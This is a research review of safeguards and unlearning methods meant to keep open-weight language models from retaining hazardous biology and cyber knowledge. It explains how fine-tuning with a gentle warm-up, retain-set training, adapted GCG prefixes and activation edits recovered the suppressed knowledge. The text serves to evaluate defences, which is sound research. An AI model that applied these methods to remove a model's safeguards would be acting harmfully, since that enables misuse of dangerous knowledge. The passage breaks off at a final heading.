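TAR reduced the success rate after fine-tuning by less than nine percentage points. But it also more than doubled the rate before any fine-tuning and made the model worse at conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritize the rate before fine-tuning, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. A developer would have to care about that rate, though, because most people who use an open-weight model never fine-tune it and would get the less safe version.

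By the end of training, the model preferred the refusal almost every time, at every stage of the simulated attacks. Those attacks used answers that human raters had rejected in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, while the test attacks used other data and ran for longer. Near-perfect resistance during training was therefore a poor guide to how the model would fare against five similar attacks that were not part of training.

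## What the retest of TAR found

Qi and colleagues published their retest of TAR in December 2024, in the same paper as their RepNoise experiments. They tested the models with the biology safeguard and left out TAR's refusal version, for which Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had reported only a marginal benefit. Tamirisa and colleagues had released two models with the biology safeguard, the original and, in October 2024, a corrected version. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the corrected version for the fine-tuning attacks.

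The attacks stayed within the limits set in TAR's preprint. Each ran for 1,000 steps, the low end of the preprint's budget for attackers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which TAR's training had simulated. Four of the six attacks came from the TAR paper's tests, and Qi and colleagues designed the other two. The percentages are scores on the WMDP biology questions. The protected model scored 28% before any attack, and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 71%.

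| Attack | Training text | Learning rate | TAR authors' result | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, batches of 32 | Forget set | Constant | Failed | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Full-parameter, batches of 64 | Forget set | Constant | About 45% | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Full-parameter, batches of 64 | Forget set | 30-step warm-up, then constant | Failed | Best of five runs above 60% |
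| LoRA, batches of 64 | Forget set | Constant | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded |
| Full-parameter, batches of 64 | Forget set | 100-step warm-up, then gradual decline | Not tried | Largely succeeded every time |
| Full-parameter, batches of 64 | Retain set | 100-step warm-up, then gradual decline | Not tried | Largely succeeded |

### Repeating the published attacks

For the first three attacks, Qi and colleagues used the original TAR code and settings and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, as they had for RepNoise. But for each attack, at least one of the five runs brought the model most of the way back to the original Llama's score.

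Other runs failed, so TAR did make these attacks unreliable, but overcoming that takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack with batches of 64 takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They ran the attacks on four Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, so the arithmetic alone needs at least about four minutes. Five such attacks total 5,000 steps, about a tenth of the 48,000 fine-tuning steps that TAR's training simulated.

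The published runs understated this variation because of a fault in how the code shuffled the data. TAR's code specified a random order, but Qi and colleagues noticed that a library for distributing the work across several processors could switch to a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. They avoided this by shuffling the examples before passing them to the training code.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem. Because of the default seed, their original tests attacked TAR only with data orders that had also occurred in the simulated attacks used to train it. When they corrected the fault and repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, they saw the same variation between runs.

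Zhang's MIT thesis (2025), *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found TAR unreliable. It tested TAR against full-parameter fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialisation (the attack's starting state) and fail from another. Zhang calls this a critical security risk, since a single success is enough to misuse the model.

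Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with the standard Hugging Face fine-tuning program. As with RepNoise, the attacks generally became more stable and more successful.

### Why a gentler start removed the defence

To find out why some attacks failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradients during training. In the constant-rate attack with batches of 32 and in the attack with a 30-step warm-up, the loss shot up within the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large (a problem called gradient explosion). The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights much more than the attacker wanted and broke the model, so the rest of the attack was training a damaged model.

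Machine-learning engineers often meet unstable training and have standard remedies for it. One is a longer warm-up. If the warm-up lasts W steps and the full learning rate is η, the rate at step t is

```
η_t = η · t / W        for t ≤ W
```

With a 100-step warm-up, the rate is 1% of its full value at the first step and 30% at the thirtieth. A 30-step warm-up has already reached the full rate by then. Qi and colleagues combined the longer warm-up with cosine decay, which lowers the rate smoothly over the rest of the run. For an attack of T steps in total, the usual formula is

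```
η_t = η · ½ · [1 + cos(π · (t − W) / (T − W))]        for t > W
```

With this schedule, the early jump in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. The attack restored most of the model's score every time, using about as much computation as before. The published attack with the 30-step warm-up had the same settings apart from the schedule, but its results varied widely between runs and it sometimes failed.

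The details of the explanation are less certain than the result. The attacks used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A gradient a thousand times larger therefore doesn't produce a proportionally larger change, and the first step moves most weights by roughly η regardless of the gradient. The damage may instead come from ordinary-sized steps in a region where the loss is very steep. A gentler start would help in that case too.

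Several results in the TAR paper fit the instability explanation. Two attacks that used a tenth of the lowest learning rate in TAR's training raised the biology score to 60% and 61%, one of them with no warm-up. A very low rate protects the attacker from an unstable start, so these results may not only reflect a gap in the range of simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR kept the hazardous-knowledge score low after an attack, the model's general knowledge score was low as well. With many of the other defences they tested, the attacked model kept its general knowledge.

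Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the same behaviour more favourably, taking the high entropy as clear evidence that TAR's training worked as intended. In one 1,000-step attack, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. An attack on LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level where knowledge usually returns.

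These accounts are compatible. TAR's training rewarded high entropy after a simulated attack, and a model that breaks down when someone starts fine-tuning it will have high entropy. The objective did not require any other kind of protection. All six simulated attacks for biology started at the full learning rate with no warm-up, so a defence that worked only against abrupt starts could do very well in training.

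Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen an entropy loss partly to avoid this kind of weakness. A loss adapted from Henderson and colleagues' 2022 method hindered the attacker only in the first few steps. With the entropy loss, the disruption lasted through the simulated attacks and often far longer, but still seems to have depended on what happened at the start.

### Recovering the knowledge from the retain set

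In the last attack in the table, Qi and colleagues used none of the forget set. They trained the protected model only on the biology part of the retain set, which is text the safeguard was supposed to leave the model able to handle. With the longer warm-up and cosine decay, this too restored most of the score on hazardous biology, whether they used the original TAR code or the standard program. As with RepNoise, they conclude that TAR had not removed the knowledge, because training on text that lacks it should not bring it back.

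The argument is somewhat weaker here than it was for RepNoise, where 100 everyday instructions were enough. Tamirisa and colleagues built these two sets by having a language model label biology-related passages as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages labelled cellular biology went into the forget set and the other 42,426 into the retain set. Automatic labelling makes mistakes, and even correctly labelled passages in the retain set could help with some WMDP questions. A thousand steps with batches of 64 go through the retain set about one and a half times, which is enough to teach a model something.

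Other results make relearning an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery. Tamirisa and colleagues had also attacked the model with the retain set, for 500 steps without a warm-up, and it then scored 24%, no better than guessing. The retest used the same source of text but added a warm-up and ran for twice as many steps. The extra steps may explain part of the difference in scores, but the text alone clearly did not teach the model the answers. Qi and colleagues also found that training on biology text could restore the model's scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, at least with some settings and seeds. Biology text teaches little about hacking, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge.

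The test with economics texts counts in TAR's favour. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated it on the corrected model, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the hazardous-biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. So not every text restores the knowledge at a low learning rate. The text may need to be fairly close to the suppressed subject, or the training may need to be longer or at a higher rate.

An honest user who adapts the model to ordinary biological text with a sensible warm-up might therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that if material from the forget set gets into a user's training data, the resulting model may perform poorly, which could make TAR harder to use in practice.

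### A low score that depended on the prompt format

The first version of the protected model had a simpler fault, which anyone could exploit without changing a single weight.

The usual WMDP test gives the model a question and four options as plain text, ending with "Answer:". Whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token counts as the model's answer. The first TAR model scored 24.0% on this test. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model, and people normally use it with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

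When Qi and colleagues put the same questions inside the chat template, the model mostly replied in sentences instead of starting with an answer letter. They had GPT-4o identify the option chosen in each reply, then had human readers do the same, and counted replies with no clear choice as wrong. The model scored above 45% by either method. Adding only the marker that opens a Llama 3 input raised its score on the ordinary letter test from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's score rose from 71.1% to 73.2%.

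A score above 45% is well below the undefended model's, so the safeguard had some effect. But it is also well above 31.3%, the preprint's average score after fine-tuning attacks. By this measure, a person could get more out of the model just by chatting with it than the preprint's fine-tuning attacks did on average.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the fault to contaminated training data. The large collection of instructions and answers they had included in the retain set to keep the model useful contained a significant amount of material that belonged in the forget set. Training therefore preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. They cleaned the data and trained a new model with the same method and settings. The retest confirmed that the new model scored close to random guessing with the chat template, whether answers were scored by letter probabilities, GPT-4o or human readers.

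This repair is good but limited. It also shows that a low WMDP score establishes little by itself. The first model had lost much of its ability to give the right letter in a particular prompt format, and the test could not distinguish that from a loss of knowledge. Qi and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable prompt formats, while accepting that nobody can try them all.

### Damage that MMLU did not reveal

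The corrected model closed this gap but was much worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 elementary questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked that none raised a security concern. The model often answered them with strings of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several alphabets.

To measure this, they used the older model GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the answers, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

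```
perplexity = exp( − (1/n) Σ log p_i )
```

Here n is the number of tokens in an answer, and p_i is the probability GPT-2 assigned to token i given the tokens before it. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the corrected model's. With other prompt formats, the corrected model's average was between 45 and 92, while the original Llama's never went above 6.

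TAR is meant to make a model produce nonsense on hazardous biology, so some damage to its answers in neighbouring subjects is unsurprising, but errors in school arithmetic are harder to justify. The next table gives percentage scores on a wider set of tests. The last two rows show how often the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better in those rows. Because the TAR models are so sensitive to the opening marker, Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without it and report the better result.

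| Test | Original Llama | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
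| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The TAR paper had relied on MMLU to show that its knowledge safeguards left the model useful. A loss of about ten points on MMLU looks moderate, but the test only requires the model to choose between four letters. GSM8K requires it to write several lines of coherent working and then state the answer in a fixed format. Some of the GSM8K failures may be due only to formatting, but in the example that Qi and colleagues print, the model starts on a problem about a woman selling duck eggs and produces nonsense within a few words.

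The results were also fragile. Adding the opening marker cut the corrected model's programming score from 21.1% to zero and its BBH score from 24.9% to 0.2%. The original Llama's scores on the same tests hardly changed.

TAR's own standard required the released model to remain capable, so these losses bear on whether TAR met it. A model that fails 95% of school arithmetic problems and can't reliably explain microbiology would find few users, so a developer would have a strong reason not to release it, however well it resisted attacks.

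The corrected model also complied with more harmful requests than the original, 18.8% of those in HEx-PHI compared with 4.3%. A developer who tested only for hazardous biology would have missed this increase. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have partly forgotten its refusal training while learning the biology safeguard.

### How an average can hide a successful attack

The preprint's main results are averages over 28 attacks on the biology model. An invented example shows what such an average can conceal. Suppose that 26 attacks fail and leave the model at 27%, close to guessing, while two succeed and restore it to 65%. The average is

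```
(26 × 27 + 2 × 65) / 28  =  832 / 28  ≈  29.7%
```

A reader who sees only 29.7% would reasonably think that the defence had held. An attacker who knows which two attacks work gets 65%.

TAR's results were close to this example. Its average after attack was 31.3%, but the two of the 28 attacks that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 trained on the same biology text and differed only in settings such as learning rate, batch size or update rule. Counting each separately gives a lot of weight to small variations on one approach.

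One response is to average within each kind of attack first, and then across the kinds. In the invented example, full-parameter fine-tuning averages 27% and LoRA 65%, which gives an overall average of 46%. This is more informative, but a security claim still shouldn't rest on it, because an attacker can choose the method. Qi and colleagues say that a security evaluation should emphasise the worst case, which here means the LoRA attacks.

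An average would be more useful for estimating how often honest users remove a safeguard by accident, but only if the mix of attacks resembled the mix of methods people use. LoRA is popular, so including only two LoRA attacks among the 28 probably gives it too little weight.

Tamirisa and colleagues report in their preprint's analysis section that the method was not robust to these two LoRA attacks, and a chart gives the score for each of the 28 attacks. But the abstract says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", with no exception for LoRA. People deciding whether to release a model are more likely to remember the abstract and the average score.

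The 2025 version has the same problem. Leaving out its two LoRA attacks on biology would lower the average of 35.2% by only two or three points. Averaging each attack over three seeds can hide a success in the same way. If two runs leave the model at 25% and the third restores it to 65%, the attack's score is 38%.

### The authors' narrower claim

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper. They accept the retest's finding that robustness at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data, but maintain that the defence holds reliably for 500 steps. When they ran the 1,000-step attack five times, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run and began to vary after that. They say they saw the same pattern in nearly all their attacks, and stress that TAR's training had simulated only 64 steps.

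They revised the paper to match, which explains the smaller attack budget and why its abstract now mentions hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The preprint's abstract called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", while the ICLR abstract says that progress on it is possible. They also acknowledge that attackers can eventually bypass such a safeguard and that it should supplement other measures.

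The narrower claim is much better supported, but it also needs qualifying. Six of the 26 attacks in the 2025 version raised the biology score above 50% within 500 steps. None of the 26 used the 100-step warm-up with cosine decay that worked every time in the retest. Qi and colleagues ran that attack for 1,000 steps, so neither paper establishes whether TAR would withstand a 500-step version. This gap matters less because, with batches of 64, the second 500 steps add only a few minutes of computation on four chips.

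## Unlearning methods and the recovery of supposedly removed knowledge

RepNoise and TAR are designed to make fine-tuning fail. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, which would make such resistance unnecessary because fine-tuning can't bring back knowledge that the weights no longer contain. On the WMDP project's website, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Between June 2024 and February 2025, four research groups published tests of such methods, and all four concluded that the methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

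### How RMU works

The best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. Researchers still build on it, as in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and tries to leave them alone on everything else. It does this at one chosen layer, by minimising:

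```
L_forget = E[ average over tokens t of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² ]       (forget set)

L_retain = E[ average over tokens t of ‖M_θ(t) − M_0(t)‖² ]    (retain set)

L = L_forget + α · L_retain
```

Here M_θ(t) is the layer's activations on token t in the model under training, and M_0(t) is the layer's activations on the same token in the original model. The direction u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The coefficient c sets how far the activations on hazardous text have to move along u, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

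CUT, an earlier version of RMU, steered the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that CUT lowered the WMDP score because it made the activations so large that later layers processed them poorly, not because of the direction. RMU therefore uses a random direction.

Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model that several of these studies use, those are layers 5, 6 and 7. The later layers keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them.

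RMU did well by the usual measures. These are percentage scores before and after unlearning:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The MMLU averages don't show some of the damage to neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B's score on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is worse than guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 84.0% to 46.0%.

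Li and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge. Linear probes on the activations did little better than chance at picking the right answers. They then tried GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request. On two sample questions, GCG made the original Yi-34B comply in under 50 steps but had still failed against the RMU version after 2,500.

Their paper is more cautious than the website. In it, they acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since the method alters only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They treated this as outside their threat model because they had designed RMU for closed models.

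That experiment can't show whether the knowledge was still there, because the forget set contains it and the model may have relearned it from there. The later studies had to work around this problem.

### Attacks that add little or no knowledge

One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge is to use attacks that can't teach the model much. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if the knowledge can be recovered without changing the weights, or by training on data largely unrelated to that knowledge. They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two models they trained themselves.

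One of these used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is a gentler form of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent is fine-tuning in reverse, in that it raises the loss on the forget set. Adding ordinary training on a retain set gives a method called gradient difference. The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so these methods easily wreck a model. NPO replaces that part with

```
L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + r^β) ]
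```

where r is the probability that the model now gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. Once r is close to zero, so is the loss, and the pressure to change the weights fades. Łucki and colleagues also added a retain term.

The other model had ordinary refusal training, using DPO, on the same hazardous topics. It served as a comparison, since unlearning is supposed to do something that refusal training doesn't. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU. The protected models scored:

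| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding a prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

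Training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, restored most of the RMU model's ability to answer hazardous questions and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten biology texts are too few to contain the answers, so the answers must already have been in the model, as with RepNoise.

Attacks that involve no training also suggest that the knowledge was still in the model. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues worked out how unlearning had shifted the activations on hazardous text, and cancelled that shift while the model ran. The RMU model then scored as well as the original. They used the original model to find the shift, but one direction per layer is very unlikely to carry the answers to 1,273 questions. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) describes a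 cruder version that removes a single direction from every layer, which reached 54.2%. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's score by 24 points by deleting 0.9% of its weights, a gain that is even harder to explain as teaching the model the answers.

Łucki and colleagues also explain why GCG had failed. The noise that RMU adds to the model's activations disrupts the standard GCG search, so the failure was weak evidence about what the model knew. A model trained with RMU reacts to signs of a hazardous topic by scrambling everything that follows. They therefore adapted GCG to search for a prefix to the question that keeps the model from reacting. The prefix they found using six questions worked across the whole test.

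RMU lost more of its effect than refusal training did under every attack in the table. The comparison is slightly biased against RMU, because the refusal-trained model had lost more general ability and perhaps had less to recover. Even so, the results don't suggest that RMU is more durable.

A higher WMDP score doesn't always mean a more helpful model, though. With some prefixes, the RMU model chose the right multiple-choice answers but still couldn't hold a conversation, while with others it talked fluently but was often wrong.

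### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish relearning removed knowledge from uncovering knowledge that was still in the model. Other researchers had measured how quickly a model relearns, but that measure lacks a baseline. If the score recovers after 100 training steps, it isn't clear whether that is fast enough to prove that the model still had the knowledge.

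Their definition of removal rests on a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world they came from. In symbols,

```
I(U(θ); Y) = 0
```

where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information. This can't be measured directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

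For example, the collection of twentieth-century dates includes the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The model answers questions about both correctly before unlearning and incorrectly afterward. The attacker then trains it on the Juan Carlos fact alone and asks it when Pac-Man came out, with four years to choose from.

Training a model on correct dates from the history of the Spanish monarchy doesn't teach it Pac-Man's release date. If unlearning removed that date, the model still has to guess after this training and will be right about a quarter of the time. But unlearning may only have given the model a general tendency to get dates wrong. In that case, training on other correct dates weakens the tendency, and the model answers the Pac-Man question correctly again. Training on the Pac-Man date itself would produce the right answer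 in either case, so it couldn't show whether unlearning had removed the date.

In the real test, Deeb and Roger did this with many facts at once. They divided each collection into five groups of 157 facts, made the model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with a different test group and kept the learning rate that worked best for the attacker. They estimated the sampling error at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

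The method depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to arrange. The original WMDP contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They also used MMLU questions, grouped so that the subjects for retraining had little in common with those for testing.

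They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. In each case they limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%. The unlearning used ordinary prose and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, to check that the model had lost the facts and not just one way of phrasing them. They report:

```
recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining
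                ────────────────────────────────────────────────
                accuracy of the original model after retraining
```

Both models received the same retraining, so that gains from practice with the question format would not count as recovered knowledge. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so only 55 of the original model's points reflect knowledge. The unlearned model has still recovered 45.4 of those, or 83%.

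Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dates until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining still recovered most of the dates. So the need to protect other abilities can't explain why RMU failed to remove the facts.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew the model still had. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on other invented birthdays. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

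A failed attack would be harder to interpret. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not help uncover the rest, and the model would pass the test with all its knowledge intact. The test also doesn't work for skills like programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did appear to remove the invented birthdays when the model had learned them through fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, though RMU's was still high. In an earlier draft these birthdays had come back too, but an ICLR reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fixing this changed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which would make them easier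 to erase. If so, researchers who test unlearning on invented facts will overrate their methods, because the hazardous knowledge in a real model comes from its original training.

### Why related text brings knowledge back

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, but public text on nearby subjects is easy to find. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether such text is enough to recover the removed knowledge. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model use the articles to write paragraphs of general background. They made sure that no paragraph directly answered any of the test questions. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on the paragraphs and asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10.

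One set of experiments used LoRA for unlearning on Zephyr-7B, which had scored 5.92 beforehand. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs then raised it to 5.2. The same fine-tuning raised the score from 1.09 to 5.2 after gradient difference and from 1 to 5.08 after NPO. A model judge can reward a fluent answer that has the details wrong, so these scores are weaker evidence about particular facts than Deeb and Roger's results. But open-ended answers are closer than multiple-choice answers to what an attacker wants.

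An experiment with lists of first names suggests how retraining can recover unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b until it could recite lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn them. Next they retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that the model never saw "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps of retraining, 48% after 12 steps and 100% after 17. With three appearances, it produced the pair in only 23% of tests after 17 steps, and with one appearance it never did.

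Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word given the words before it. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves the associations between the words in place. When the model relearned to generate "Anthony", "Mark" also became more likely. The effect was stronger the more often the two words had appeared together.

This may also explain why Deeb and Roger couldn't recover the invented birthdays after two of the methods. The birthdays were unrelated to one another, so relearning some didn't help the model recover the rest. Real scientific knowledge is interconnected, and a developer can't remove the links between ordinary and dangerous virology without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. Li and colleagues seem to have met this problem while developing RMU. They had collected biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, which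 was less likely to reteach what they wanted the model to lose.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) contradicts part of this account. In its experiments, sharing a topic with the forget set played only a limited role in recovery, and the main cause was sharing its sentence structure. Forget sets tend to repeat the same few sentence forms, and varying them consistently suppressed this recovery. It also made unlearning faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities. This is a promising remedy for accidental recovery, when a user fine-tunes on harmless data, but recovery is harder to prevent when an attacker trains on the hazardous subject itself.

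Hu and colleagues also had a partial failure with RMU. Fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences on the unlearned subject effectively, which resembles what Łucki and colleagues saw with their prefixes. The RMU results from Łucki and colleagues and from Deeb and Roger rest on multiple-choice accuracy, so they establish that the model can still recognise the right answer but are weaker evidence of whether it could explain it.

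### Eight methods undone within sixteen steps

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used eight methods, including RMU, RepNoise and TAR, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added the model that TAR's developers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations.

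To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated an unlearning score:

```
score = (drop in WMDP score − drop in general ability)
        ──────────────────────────────────────────────
        (original WMDP score − chance)
```

The measure of general ability combines two exam-style tests, MMLU and AGIEval, with MT-Bench, a conversation test that counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model performs at chance on hazardous biology and has kept all of its general ability. The table shows the version of each method with the best unlearning score. The WMDP columns show percentage scores on the biology questions, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

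| Method | Unlearning score | MT-Bench | WMDP, no attack | WMDP, best prompt attack | WMDP, best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 7.8 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 1.3 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 6.8 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 7.1 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 7.1 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 7.6 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
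| Representation Rerouting | 0.96 | 7.6 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 1.2 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 7.8 | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Representation Rerouting and Erasure of Language Memory have near-perfect unlearning scores, but tampering returned them to 66% and 71%. The unlearning score measures the model as released, and a good score evidently doesn't mean the knowledge is gone.

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. One attack, a single step on a batch of 64 examples, raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. In 2023, Qi and colleagues needed five steps to undo much of Llama 2's refusal training, so by this measure unlearning is no more resistant to fine-tuning than refusal training.

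Some of the attacks trained on the forget set, which contains hazardous material, but a single step on 64 examples can hardly teach a model a quarter of a broad biology exam. Such fast recovery is evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. This evidence is less rigorous than Deeb and Roger's test because the experiment didn't measure how fast a model without the knowledge would learn.

TAR was the only method that resisted the 16-step attack, and Che and colleagues thought this unremarkable because the model could barely write fluent text. The result also doesn't conflict with the earlier retest, in which attackers trained for 1,000 steps and used a long warm-up to get past TAR's unstable start. A 16-step attack ends well before that point.

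Among the methods that left a usable model, RMU held up best, with 57% after the strongest attack, but it had been the easiest to undo in the experiments of Łucki and colleagues. The two studies used different base models, training data and attacks, so rankings like these probably shouldn't guide the choice of method.

### Tampering as a guide to unseen prompt attacks

The prompt attacks in the table did much less damage than the tampering. The best of them recovered only two points against Representation Rerouting. That is good news for closed deployment, unless someone finds a better prompt. A developer can't try every prompt, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could give some warning of untried attacks.

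For each model, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge in 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a harder case, a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts can do, but the estimate is often far too high. For Representation Rerouting, it would have suggested a score of up to 66%, but the best prompt attack reached 28%. A developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would reject models that no known prompt can break.

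Milder kinds of tampering were better at predicting which models would do worse. The effects of deleting weights, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text and disturbing the activations all correlated positively with those of the prompt attacks. Correlations with the secret attack were weaker, but they persisted for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt result, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

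They also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the models, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. That would make sense if most unlearning methods block access to the knowledge without removing it, since many kinds of attack could get past a weak block.

All 65 models derive from one original, and most come in groups of eight from the same training run, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

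### Whether any method removed the knowledge

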